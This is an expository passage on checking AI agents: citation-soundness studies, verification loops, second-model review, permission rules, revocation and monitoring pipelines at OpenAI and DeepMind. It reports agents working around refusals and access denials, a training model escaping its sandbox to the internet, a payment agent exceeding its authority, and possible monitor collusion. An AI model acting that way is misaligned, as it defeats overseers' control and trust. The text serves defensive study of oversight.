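Salas defines two conditions on the records an agent cites as grounds for a decision. Let G be the set of records that are in force, authoritative and applicable to the case, and let C be the set the agent cites.

- **Soundness**, C ⊆ G: every record the agent cites really governs the case.
- **Completeness**, G ⊆ C: the agent cites every record that governs the case. This applies when the decision needs all of them.

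Suppose the finance manager had approved invoice 208 in a record numbered 81. G would then contain purchase order 61 and approval 81. If an agent cited both of these and also approval 77, which is for invoice 193, its citations would be complete but unsound. Citing only the purchase order would be sound but incomplete.

In the actual run there is no approval 81, so G contains only the purchase order. The agent cited the order and approval 77, so it fails on soundness. But because G contains only records that exist, the agent would have met both conditions if it had left out approval 77, even though the payment was unauthorized. The company therefore also needs a rule stating which kinds of record a decision requires.

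Salas tested these ideas in several small studies, mostly with Phi-4, a small language model from Microsoft. Salas works there but did this research independently. Salas invented all the cases in the three studies that follow and also wrote the rules.

Study 1 tested a model's citations. Salas wrote five business cases and 13 records, including drafts, expired waivers and research notes, and ran each case three times. In the direct version, the model received the four records that best matched a search, then chose an action and its citations. It chose the right action in all 15 runs but cited records that did not govern the case in 6. In another version, the model could request a separate check of which records applied. It again chose the right action every time, and all its citations were correct. When Salas made the check compulsory, the model cited an irrelevant exception in 2 of 15 runs.

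The six wrong citations came from the same two cases in each of the three repetitions, so they amount to two failures. In both cases no governing record existed, and the model cited something anyway, much as the payment agent did with approval 77. The versions with the extra step made 21 and 26 model calls, compared with 15 for the direct version, excluding a shared search step. Salas acknowledges that the study can't show how much of the improvement comes from the extra step and how much from keeping a permanent record.

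Study 2 tested whether the workflow would close a task without the required evidence. Taking on a new supplier involved six obligations, and Salas arranged for one of them, a data-processing agreement, to lack that evidence. Phi-4 reviewed the plan against a general checklist before work began, and both versions of the workflow used the reviewed plan. The control version closed the task in all three runs, based on its own claim of completion, while MATRIX left it open in all three. Three further runs allowed one retry. In each, MATRIX kept the failed receipt, named the missing evidence, checked the countersigned replacement and then closed the task. The control again closed the task without valid evidence each time.

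The self-review produced a complete plan, but reviewing a plan does not check the work. The test's design partly determined this result, since Salas planted the gap and gave the control no verifier. Still, the result shows that a general instruction to check one's plan does not replace a verifier. In a later test of a separate part of the software, MATRIX itself wrongly closed two of three deceptive cases because a revised answer from the model bypassed the final check. Salas has since repaired the fault.

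Study 4 tested the kind of rule that invoice 208 needed. Salas removed a required type of policy from two cases and ran them 12 times in all. Phi-4 never proposed **escalation**, which means handing the decision to a person, but the rule forced it every time. Salas then ran 12 complete cases 120 times in all, and the rule never intervened, though Salas added these cases only after seeing the first result.

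### Enforcing a rule and having the right rule

The rule in Study 4 worked on cases written by the same person who wrote the rule. In Study 6, Salas tested a completeness rule on material from other sources. Separate language-model sessions assembled 30 packets of case documents, and other sessions, which had no access to the rule, judged whether each packet was complete.

| Judgment of the reviewers | Blocked by the rule | Let through |
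|---|---|---|
| Incomplete: 23 packets | 23 | 0 |
| Complete: 7 packets | 7 | 0 |

The rule agreed with the reviewers on 23 of 30 packets, or 77%, but a program that blocked every packet would score the same. Salas then tried to make the rule recognise different wordings and tested it on a larger set of 20 incomplete and 20 complete packets. It blocked all the incomplete ones and let through only 3 of the complete ones. Even this result may be too favourable, because Salas had already seen the original packets.

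The reviewers were language models, and the first two agreed on only 26 of the 30 packets, so some of their judgments may be wrong. But such errors are very unlikely to explain why the rule rejected every complete packet. Salas treats this failure as decisive evidence against any claim that the rule works in general, and did not use the later comparisons that depended on the rule.

MATRIX did what its rules required in all these studies. Study 6 shows that a program can enforce a rule perfectly even when the rule is wrong for the cases it is applied to. The same could happen with invoices. Suppose version 2 refuses any payment that differs from the approved amount, and managers at a second office approve amounts before tax. The code will compare the two numbers correctly and block every properly approved invoice from that office that includes tax.

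Repeating the original test cases would not reveal this. The company needs cases that should pass as well as cases that should fail, written by people who did not write the rule. Salas proposes such a study as the next step, with policy owners, document authors and reviewers who had no part in designing MATRIX. It would measure false blocks and the reviewers' workload.

### The verification loop and its reliability

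A verifier can also help correct errors before the agent commits to a result. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) describes a loop with four stages. The agent *executes* an action. The system *observes* the result by a different route from the one that produced it, and *compares* it with what the task required. If they differ, the agent *corrects* the result and the system observes it again.

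Dastidar's company, Leni, sells an AI business analyst that edits spreadsheets. The model writes formulas with a tool that cannot calculate them, so it has no access to their values. The system then opens the file in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice, recalculates everything and reads the values back. A small model trained for this purpose compares the values with the task, and if it finds a discrepancy, the original model fixes it. The loop runs at most twice.

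A simple model of reliability shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose a task has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The whole task then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, ten steps succeed together only about 60% of the time. Checking each step changes its chance of success to

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Here c is the share of errors the verifier catches, and r is the share of caught errors that the agent repairs. Similarly, f is the share of correct steps the verifier wrongly flags, and b is the share of those that the agent damages by trying to repair them. The first term counts correct steps that stay correct, and the second counts errors that the loop catches and fixes. The loop helps only if (1 − p)cr is greater than pfb.

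Leni measured these quantities on 397 spreadsheet tasks. The agent's first result contained an error in 40 of them. The verifier caught 8 of these errors and the agent repaired 6 of those, which gives c = 0.20 and r = 0.75. The verifier raised no false alarms on the 357 correct results. With these values and p = 0.95 as before, p′ is 0.9575, and the ten-step task succeeds about 65% of the time instead of 60%. If half of all false alarms led to damage, false alarms on only about 1.6% of correct steps would cancel the gain. A verifier that catches few errors is therefore useful only if its false alarms are very rare.

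The formula assumes that steps fail independently, but in practice one wrong number can make every later step wrong. It also predicts that checking helps more on longer tasks, but Dastidar says the available data do not test this prediction.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Model alone | Whole system | Gain from the check itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench Verified | 400 | 80.25% | 91.25% | 1.5 points |
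| GAIA (research with many tool calls) | 165 | about 60% | 75.2% | about 1 point |
| BullshitBench v2 (questions with invented premises) | 100 | 87% | 97% | not measured separately |

Most of the improvement on spreadsheets, 9.5 of 11 points, came from better instructions and other software around the model. The other 1.5 points came from the check, which led to six repaired tasks. Catching the 32 errors the verifier missed would add up to 8 more points, whereas perfectly repairing the errors it already catches would add half a point.

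Dastidar is Leni's founder and chief executive, and nobody outside the company has replicated the results. The model's own score on the spreadsheet benchmark comes from a public leaderboard, but its score on GAIA is an internal estimate. Dastidar advises treating differences of less than about 3 points between runs as unresolved, and the isolated gains on both benchmarks are smaller than that. However, the paper is unusually open about unfavourable findings. It withdraws an earlier company score of 77.6% on GAIA, which had mixed single attempts with the best of several.

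Leni also tried having the model that had written the spreadsheet do the comparison, and repairs fell from six to two. A model may be a poor judge of its own work, or the small model may have done better because of its training. Testing a strong model from another developer would have helped to separate these explanations, but Leni did not include one. The result also comes from a single internal run.

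### When a second model adds a check

A second model can differ from the first in what it has already read, how it was trained and what evidence it can obtain. Each of these differences guards against different errors.

A new session of the same model can sometimes catch an agent's false claims using evidence the agent already had. The agents in *RUIBench*, which included OpenAI's Codex, made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again. A new session of Codex's underlying model recognised 81% of the false claims when shown the last images Codex had received. This figure covers only false claims, so it doesn't show how many true claims the new session would have rejected.

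Adding a review by a different model may catch more errors, but the gain may depend on how good a reviewer that model is. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 64 errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

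The two reviewers in the mixed pair also found more of the same errors than independent reviewers would. Claude found 56 errors in its single review and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 different errors, whereas independent reviewers with the same counts would have found about 96. Song worked alone, used a program to match findings to errors without checking the matches by hand, and took the headline comparison from one of the better pairs of runs. The experiment gives stronger support for using a capable second reviewer than for using a different company's model.

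Agreement between two models is weak evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes, and other studies give reasons to expect this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models' errors coincide more often when both models are accurate, or when they share a developer or a basic design. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests language models on answers that a cheaper, specialised grading model had confidently misgraded. On one set of 84 such errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched the grading model's mistake, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

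The second model can also lose its independence if it learns what somebody else has concluded. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four models tools to inspect an agent's work, then added one sentence falsely stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. This sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it. In one example, the model confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived but still marked the run as a failure. In most of the reversals by the two Claude models, the model investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert. A company should therefore give the second model the task and access to the evidence, and withhold earlier verdicts where possible.

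For invoice 208, how the checker searches matters more than which model it uses. Two models from different developers that search for an approval under the supplier's name will both find approval 77, and may both accept it. A few lines of code that search by invoice number will find no approval and stop the payment. A second model is more useful where no such lookup is possible, such as judging whether "oak desks, set of twelve" on the invoice means the same goods as "office furniture, phase 2" on the order.

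## Checking actions against permissions

A few lines of code that compared the action with the company's permissions would have stopped the payment of invoice 208. To write them, the company has to state its permissions precisely enough for a program to test. It also has to run the program at a point where it can still block the payment.

### What a permission contains

A **permission** is a rule that defines which actions an agent may take, what it may act on, who authorized it and when the permission expires. An approval is a permission for a single action. The table shows the payment agent's standing permission next to approval 77, which the agent misused.

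| Part | Standing permission | Approval 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Payment agent | Payment agent |
| Action | Pay | Pay |
| Target | Any invoice that matches a purchase order | Invoice 193 |
| Scope | Up to 5,000 euros per invoice | 6,400 euros, once |
| Expiry | End of the year | 17:00 the same day |
| Delegating authority | Accounts department | Finance manager |

Leaving part of an approval blank widens the permission. If approval 77 had named only the supplier, the amount would have been the only sign that it did not cover invoice 208. An approval without an expiry stays usable after prices or staff have changed. A company may also want approvals to lapse when it changes the workflow. The delegating authority matters because nobody can pass on a right they do not have. If the finance manager may approve at most 10,000 euros, an approval for 12,000 is invalid even if the manager's signature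 is genuine.

Paduraru and colleagues reduce the check to one line. Each agent i has a capability set Kᵢ, which lists the services it may call, with permitted parameter ranges and rate limits. An action a is authorised if

cap(a) ⊆ Kᵢ

where cap(a) is the set of capabilities that the action needs. Their list has no expiry date and no record of who granted the capability, so a company would have to add both.

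### Able, allowed and wanted

An agent's permissions can differ from its abilities and from what its **principal**, the person or organisation it acts for, wants. With an unrestricted bank login, the payment agent can pay anyone any amount until the account is empty. It is allowed to pay matched invoices up to 5,000 euros, and larger ones with approval. The company wants to pay for goods that arrived in good condition.

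Suppose the finance manager approves invoice 208 and half the desks then arrive broken. The agent is allowed to pay, but the company no longer wants it to. In the actual run, nobody had allowed the agent to pay, though the company may well have wanted to pay for its furniture. Paduraru and his co-authors would count these as different failures. A run that breaks a stated rule is a contract failure, a run that misses its purpose is a task failure, and either can happen without the other.

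A company can bring what an agent can do closer to what it is allowed to do through **least privilege**, the principle that every program and user should have only the rights the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among their design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The payment agent's bank login could be limited to paying suppliers on a fixed list, up to 20,000 euros a day. The agent then could not pay anyone else, even if it ignored all its instructions.

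Schneider explains in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that how finely a company can apply least privilege depends on the terms in which it writes its rules. An operating system controls access to files and connections, so it can allow or block contact with the bank, while rules written in terms of invoices and approvals can distinguish one payment from another.

### Blocking beforehand and detecting afterwards

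A checker can block actions, by approving or refusing each one before the agent takes it, or detect violations by reading the trace later. Blocking can prevent harm, but the checker has to decide at once, from past events alone, and a mistaken refusal delays legitimate work. Detection can use later evidence. If an agent buys desks for a company, for example, the checker can wait for the bank statement and the delivery. But if it then finds a violation, the company has to recover its money from the supplier.

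Blocking also requires **complete mediation**, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, which means checking every access to every object for authority. A forgotten test connection to the bank is enough to defeat it. Schneider adds that the controlled program must not be able to alter the checker, and that the rule must cover every way of performing the action. In his example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file fails if the program can send a message in a way the rule's author did not think of. For the payment agent, "payment" might have to include refunds, direct debits and gift cards.

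In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues say that a blocker must be sound and transparent. A sound blocker stops every run that breaks the policy, and a transparent one never stops a run that complies. A blocker that refuses every payment is sound but not transparent, and Salas's completeness rule had the same fault.

### The invoice rule as a formula

Version 2 of the workflow needs this rule: before every payment above 5,000 euros there must be an unexpired, unused approval for the same invoice and amount. The company gives each invoice its own number, so the rule need not mention the supplier. As a formula, it is

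∀p [ m(p) > 5000 → ∃a ( u(p) = a ∧ a < p ∧ v(a) = v(p) ∧ m(a) = m(p) ∧ t(p) ≤ x(a) ∧ ¬∃q ( q < p ∧ u(q) = a ) ) ]

Here p and q are payments, a is an approval, m is the amount, v is the invoice number, t is the time of payment, and x is the expiry time. u(p) is the approval that payment p cites, and a < p means a comes before p in the trace. The last part, beginning with ¬∃q, requires that no earlier payment has cited the same approval.

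A blocker can avoid searching the whole trace at every payment by keeping a memory of earlier events. Schneider describes such a checker, the **security automaton**, which updates its state as each event arrives and stops the program before any event that the current state does not permit. For the invoice rule, the state is a list of unused approvals. Each new approval adds an entry, and each payment above 5,000 euros must match an entry, which the checker then removes.

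| Trace | Event | Unused approvals beforehand | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | 09:05:00, finance manager approves invoice 208 for 7,200 euros until 17:00 | None | Adds approval 81 |
| Passing | 09:14:20, agent requests 7,200 euros for invoice 208, citing approval 81 | 81 | Allows the payment and removes 81 |
| Failing | 08:50:00, finance manager approves invoice 193 for 6,400 euros until 17:00 | None | Adds approval 77 |
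| Failing | 09:14:20, agent requests 7,200 euros for invoice 208, citing approval 77 | 77 | Blocks the payment because invoice and amount differ |

If the agent in the passing trace lost the bank's reply and ordered the payment again, the list would be empty and the checker would block the second payment of 7,200 euros. It would also block the second attempt if the first order had never reached the bank. Somebody would then have to check the account statement and restore the approval.

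The trace of one run is not enough for this check, because the manager gave approval 81 before the run began and a different run might already have used it. The checker therefore has to keep its list between runs and receive events from both the approvals system and the harness.

### What a finite trace can settle

A checker has only the events so far, and these are not enough to decide some requirements. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) distinguishes two kinds of requirement, and defines both by treating a requirement as the set P of all runs that satisfy it.

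A **safety property** requires that some bad thing never happens. If a run breaks it, there is a definite point at which this happens, and nothing afterwards can repair it. Formally, P is a safety property if for every run σ outside P there is a number i such that

σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β

where σᵢ is the first i steps of σ. The invoice rule is a safety property. Once the agent has paid invoice 208 without approval, the run has broken the rule, and an approval an hour later does not change that. The trace up to event 4 is enough to prove the violation. A trace without a violation proves only that the agent has complied so far.

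A **liveness property** requires that something good eventually happens. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has at least one continuation β such that αβ ∈ P. "The company eventually pays every invoice" is an example. If invoice 208 is still open after a year, the company could still pay it tomorrow, so the year's trace does not refute the requirement. No finite trace can confirm it either, because the next invoice might stay unpaid for ever.

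Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the agent pays invoice 208, but only after approval" combines the safety property "the agent does not pay before approval" with the liveness property "the agent eventually pays". A trace can refute the safety property, but it cannot refute the liveness property while the run continues, because the agent may still pay. Alpern and Schneider model a run that has ended as repeating its final state forever, so if the agent stops in the state "exhausted" before paying, it will never pay the invoice in that run, though it might in another.

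### Deadlines

A deadline turns the liveness requirement into a safety property. If the company must settle every invoice within 30 days, an invoice still open on day 31 is a violation that no later payment can undo, and a detector can report it.

Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A checker that works by blocking actions cannot enforce this rule, because time keeps passing even after it halts the program. If the limit counted program steps instead, the checker could enforce it by halting the program.

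Basin and his co-authors therefore distinguish actions that a checker can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. One of their examples forbids logins for three time units after a failure, which a checker can enforce by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed. The other requires a delivery within three time units of a request. A checker cannot enforce this rule, because the violation happens at a tick, which it cannot prevent. Similarly, the company can enforce a ban on paying a supplier within 24 hours of a change to its bank details, but can only detect that an invoice is overdue. It could set an alarm for day 25, when somebody still has time to pay.

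The difficulty extends to duties that have no deadline. In one of Schneider's examples, once a customer has paid, a checker blocks every action by the seller except delivery. The seller can still stop working altogether, leaving the customer with nothing.

### Requirements that compare runs

Some requirements concern more than one run. Suppose the company has another agent negotiate the price of furniture, with a limit of 8,000 euros that the agent must not reveal. The agent offers 7,600 euros. The trace of this run doesn't show whether the offer reveals the limit. If the agent always offers 95% of its limit, so that it would have offered 9,500 euros with a limit of 10,000, a supplier who has noticed this can calculate the limit.

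*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) provides the theory for such cases. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if every run of the system is in the set. A **hyperproperty** is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the whole set of its possible runs is one of those sets. Secrecy requirements are the main example. One of them, noninterference, requires every run to have a counterpart without the secret inputs that looks the same to an outsider. Requirements on averages can also be hyperproperties. If the mean response time over all runs must be under one second, whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

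For some hyperproperties, a few traces are still enough to show a violation. One secrecy requirement is that runs that look the same to an outsider at first must continue to look the same. Two traces that look the same at first and then diverge are enough to show that a system violates it. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement **k-safety** if k traces are always enough to show a violation, and prove that it can be checked as an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. The company could run two copies of the negotiating agent with different limits and compare their offers. But if the agent uses a language model, two copies may make different offers by chance even with the same limit, so the company would have to compare how often each offer occurs over many runs.

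Secrecy can also fail when a revision only removes some of a system's behaviour. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it meets the requirement that they not depend on the secret. A revised version that always outputs the secret bit adds no new behaviour, yet it reveals the secret every time. The invoice rule cannot fail this way, because it applies to each run separately, and removing some possible runs does not change the others.

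### Contracts in the Trace-Based Assurance Framework

In March 2026, Paduraru and his co-authors proposed a framework that expresses requirements as contracts. A **step contract** is a yes-or-no test on the record of one step, such as whether the payment agent may call the bank with these parameters. A **trace contract** is a test on the whole run or the run so far, such as the invoice rule. The type of action determines which step contracts apply. For example, a tool call triggers permission checks, and a final answer triggers checks for unsupported claims and personal data. Each step's record includes a verdict that lists any broken contracts, their severity and the system's response, so a reader can go straight to the first violation.

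One of their contract templates requires a verification step shortly before any call that has side effects. If the company counted the approval search at event 3 as verification, the payment of invoice 208 would pass. The company therefore has to specify what the verification step must establish, as well as require that it take place.

Another template deals with agents that never finish. It counts unresolved subtasks, pending approvals and active retries, and requires the total to fall at least once in every window of w steps unless the run ends. This replaces "the agent eventually makes progress", which no finite trace can refute, with a deadline counted in steps.

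Before a tool call takes effect, a mediator allows it, blocks it or rewrites it. The mediator can rewrite a call by removing confidential text, forcing a number into a safe range or turning the call into a request for approval. A request for approval would suit invoice 208, since the finance manager could then decide on the 7,200 euros. Forcing the number into range would be a mistake, because the agent would pay 5,000 euros, which needs no approval, and leave the supplier 2,200 euros short. The framework also allows a verifier to give approvals in place of a person, so a rule that requires approval should state who may give it.

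The mediator can be stricter with an agent that has recently broken contracts. Each agent has a trust score between 0 and 1, and when the score is low, the mediator can shrink the agent's capability set or send its work to a verifier. Paduraru and his co-authors describe the score as a practical aid, not a security guarantee.

They had not built a prototype. Their proposed evaluation would compare four versions of the system: one without the mediator, one with the mediator alone, one that adds capability limits, and one that adds both capability limits and trust scores. Each version would run repeatedly under normal conditions, with injected faults, and with disturbances chosen to cause violations. The evaluation has not been run, so nobody has measured how many violations the mediator would prevent or how much legitimate work it would block.

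### Delegation and revocation

Agents often pass part of a task to other agents, along with the authority to do it. Suppose the accounts department authorises both the payment agent and a purchasing agent. Both agents let a search agent read the approvals system, and the search agent lets an outside firm's translation agent read foreign-language approvals. After the trouble with invoice 208, the company withdraws the payment agent's delegation to the search agent. It then needs to know which agents have lost their authority to read approvals.

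Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat each delegation as an arrow in a graph G. An agent has authority as long as at least one chain of valid delegations leads to it from a trusted starting point, here the accounts department. If reach(G) is the set of agents that such chains reach, withdrawing delegation e removes the authority of

T(e) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

These are the agents that depended on e in every one of their chains.

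| Withdrawn delegation | Agents that lose authority |
|---|---|
| Payment agent to search agent | None |
| Purchasing agent to search agent | None |
| Both of these | Search agent and translation agent |
| Search agent to translation agent | Translation agent |

Three simpler methods give wrong results on this small graph. Some systems cancel the recipient of a withdrawn delegation and everything below it, so when the payment agent's delegation ends, they would also stop the search agent's work for the purchasing agent. A system that cancels only agents within the company would leave the outside translation agent active after both delegations to the search agent had ended. A third method calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately and combines the results. Withdrawing either delegation to the search agent alone removes no agent's authority, so this method finds no effect, although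 withdrawing both removes the authority of two agents. In 39,991 sets of withdrawals from randomly generated graphs, this method missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

Liu and his co-authors also tested their rule on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for multi-agent systems. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, which gave 500 traces and 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent held authority from more than one other agent. They then simulated 1,960 withdrawals, one at a time, and compared the methods.

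Cancelling everything below the withdrawn delegation gave the right result in 35.7% of cases. This method cancelled the shared agent in all 320 selected cases where the agent should have kept its authority, though these amount to only 16 different cases because the repetitions were deterministic. Cancelling only within one organisation was right in 49.0% of cases, but missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed an organisational boundary. VERA's rule was right in every case, but this was certain in advance because the rule defines the right answer.

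The workflows also came from the researchers themselves. To check how common shared agents are, they extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 applications by other developers. In 31 of the graphs, at least one component had more than one parent. The graphs show how the programs route work, which is only indirect evidence of how they delegate authority.

VERA uses signatures so that another organisation can check a revocation without asking a central service. The organisation that runs an agent signs a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted, so nobody can make the agent look unauthorised by leaving one out. In the LangGraph test, the verifier rejected all 260 attempts to leave out a delegation and all 500 revocations signed by someone without the right to revoke. For a graph of 1,000 agents, finding those that lose authority took about 1 millisecond and checking the proof took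 about 230 milliseconds. This check happens once per revocation rather than at every tool call.

The formula applies only where one valid chain is enough. If two managers must both authorise an agent, losing either authorisation should end the agent's authority, so the company needs a different calculation. The company must also treat each permission separately, since a right to read orders does not replace a lost right to read approvals.

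VERA does not deliver the revocation to the agents concerned either. Liu and his co-authors suggest estimating the resulting exposure as v(TTL + δ), where v is the rate of operations, TTL is how long a system relies on a stored permission, and δ is the delay in delivering the revocation. If an agent makes two payments a minute, permissions are stored for five minutes and delivery takes one minute, the agent could make 12 payments after the company had revoked its authority. In the design by Rhodes and Kang, a revocation does not invalidate earlier actions that were valid when the agent took them.

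### Permitted steps and a harmful sequence

An agent can stay within its permissions at every step and still do harm. Suppose a supplier bills an order of 9,800 euros in two invoices of 4,900 euros each. The payment agent matches both invoices to the order. Neither payment is large enough to need approval, so the checker allows both, and the agent pays the full 9,800 euros without a manager deciding whether to spend it.

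A stricter rule would handle this case. The company could require approval for any payment that would bring unapproved payments to one supplier above 5,000 euros within 30 days. This rule is still a safety property, and a checker that keeps running totals can enforce it by blocking the second payment. The same approach works for other harms that can be described in advance as a forbidden sequence of events, provided that the checker receives those events and can block the last of them.

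Tighter rules also stop harmless work. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the looser one, but may forbid runs that the looser policy allows. At the extreme, a policy that forbids everything enforces every safety property. Under the new rule, the fourth invoice from a caterer that bills 1,500 euros a week would need a manager's approval, although nothing is wrong with it. A supplier that bills through two firms could still avoid the limit, and the company would need another rule.

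The sequence can also extend over several runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that stores a secret in k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. One share reveals nothing, so if k runs each output a different share, each run looks harmless on its own. A checker that keeps a record across all runs could count the shares and withhold the last one. A tighter rule works here too, because the company knows which outputs are shares.

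Nobody can draw up such a list for the negotiating agent. Whether an offer of 7,600 euros reveals the limit depends on what the agent would have offered under a different limit, and no rule about single runs captures exactly that. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent such leaks enforce a stricter policy, which also rules out runs that leak nothing. For instance, the company could withhold the limit from the agent, which then could not reveal it but would have to ask a person about every counter-offer.

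## Monitors and human reviewers

Rules written in advance don't cover all misconduct, so a company also needs people or models to read traces and judge what the agent was doing. A **monitor** is a program or model that reads traces during or after runs and raises alerts for people to examine.

### What rules miss

The invoice rule would have blocked the payment of invoice 208, but it would not have shown why the agent tried to make it. Many agents write out their reasoning, called a **chain of thought**, before they act. If the agent wrote before event 4 that approval 77 covered every invoice from this supplier, it made a mistake that a better search would correct. If it wrote that approval 77 was for another invoice but nobody would check, the tool calls would be the same, but the problem would be worse because the agent knowingly ignored a limit. It may be doing the same in other runs,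 so the company should check them.

Intent here means the outcome that a series of actions works towards. A monitor can also look for deception, such as a final report that leaves out a failed check, and for odd behaviour. For example, a payment agent that opens personnel files breaks no rule about payments, but somebody should ask why it opened them.

The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* describes an OpenAI agent that was collecting public data on medical spending. When Australia's Medicare website refused it access by one route, it tried another. Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity academic at Monash University, says a monitoring system should have treated this as a warning sign. A simple rule could flag every new attempt after a refusal, but it would also flag a payment agent that asks the finance manager to approve a blocked payment, which is what the company wants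 it to do. Telling the two apart requires judging the purpose of the new attempt.

People cannot make that judgment for every run. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) notes that nobody can realistically review more than 10,000 lines of complex code by hand. It also reports that models often openly state in their reasoning that they plan to cheat, and a second model can detect this. OpenAI has also used reasoning models to look for failures nobody had thought to test for. These models infer from a user's reactions that something went wrong, sometimes before the user has noticed.

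Monitored agents still need rules. Arora objects that in many monitoring systems, the monitor compares the trace with a vague idea of good behaviour because companies deploy agents without stating what the agents may do.

### From trace to response

A monitoring pipeline has five stages. The company selects traces, a model scores them, the score and the type of problem determine a severity level, a person reviews the serious cases, and somebody responds. They may pause the agent, withdraw a permission or change the workflow.

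OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes such a pipeline for the company's internal use. Four automated layers precede the human response, and each examines fewer cases than the one before, at greater cost. Two news reports, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), give the details.

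| Layer | What it examines | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes (small classifiers) | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Everything it flags, plus a random 5% of the rest |
| 1. Reviewer model | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls | Suspicious cases |
| 2. Investigating agent | The agent's full history; it can also run code in isolation | Cases that may need action or study |
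| 3. Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript together with network records | Alerts to people |

OpenAI includes the random 5% because it does not yet know how well the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Without it, anything the probes missed would go unreviewed. Traffic from the training of OpenAI's most advanced models and from its internal coding bypasses the probes and goes to the reviewer model.

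The network records give layer 3 an independent source with which to compare the agent's transcript.

### Before, during or after the action

A company can review a trace after the session ends, review it while the agent is still working, or hold an action until a monitor has judged it. The run that paid invoice 208 lasted 21 seconds. A review half an hour later, or a monitor that checked running sessions once a minute, would have found the fault only after the money had left. To prevent the payment, the company would have had to hold it until a monitor had judged it.

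For longer runs, near-live review can limit the damage. In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. For training runs and internal coding, the reviewer model reads the trace at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. A turn, the work between two user messages, can last hours, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart, according to NDTV Profit.

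Holding actions is the safest of these methods and the most disruptive. If a monitor wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, an agent that takes 100 harmless actions has a 63% chance of being needlessly interrupted at least once. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) therefore match the method to the danger. Under their plan for Google DeepMind's internal agents, delayed review is enough for reversible, low-risk actions, but particularly dangerous ones, such as major cyberattacks, must be blocked in real time. By that standard, the company could hold large payments and review the agent's searches afterwards.

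### OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI released the largest published account of monitoring in daily use, describing how it watches the coding agents its own staff use. These agents can read the documentation and code of some of OpenAI's safeguards. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's newest models. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, it read the whole conversation, including reasoning, tool calls and results. It assigned a category and a severity level, and sent suspicious cases to human reviewers.

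Over five months, OpenAI's system monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of agents' work). About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming. The most common problem was agents trying too hard to work around restrictions. One agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways past it before choosing a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this behavior and rewrote them, which made such incidents rarer but did not eliminate them.

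The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and others they had not. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, and both they and the monitor may miss subtle faults. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real traffic. The absence of top-level alerts is therefore weak evidence that no serious misconduct occurred.

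Critics also objected that OpenAI was using its latest model to monitor copies of itself, which might not report one another if the model ever did scheme. One of the system's developers agreed that the company needs to measure collusion, and replied that several monitors, including older models, read every trajectory. That helps, though related models may also overlook the same fault without colluding. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), a comparison of three laboratories, reports that Anthropic uses monitors that are weaker than the models they watch. A weaker model is less capable of carrying out a hidden plan but more likely to misunderstand complicated work.

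OpenAI said in March that less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, tested the system in July and August. They estimated that about 10% of the coding traffic due for monitoring might have gone unreviewed between May and July, Diario TI reports. The figures cover different periods, so OpenAI's may have been right when it was published. But a company evidently has to keep measuring coverage after setting up a monitor. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the faults the testers found.

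### Judging a sequence of actions

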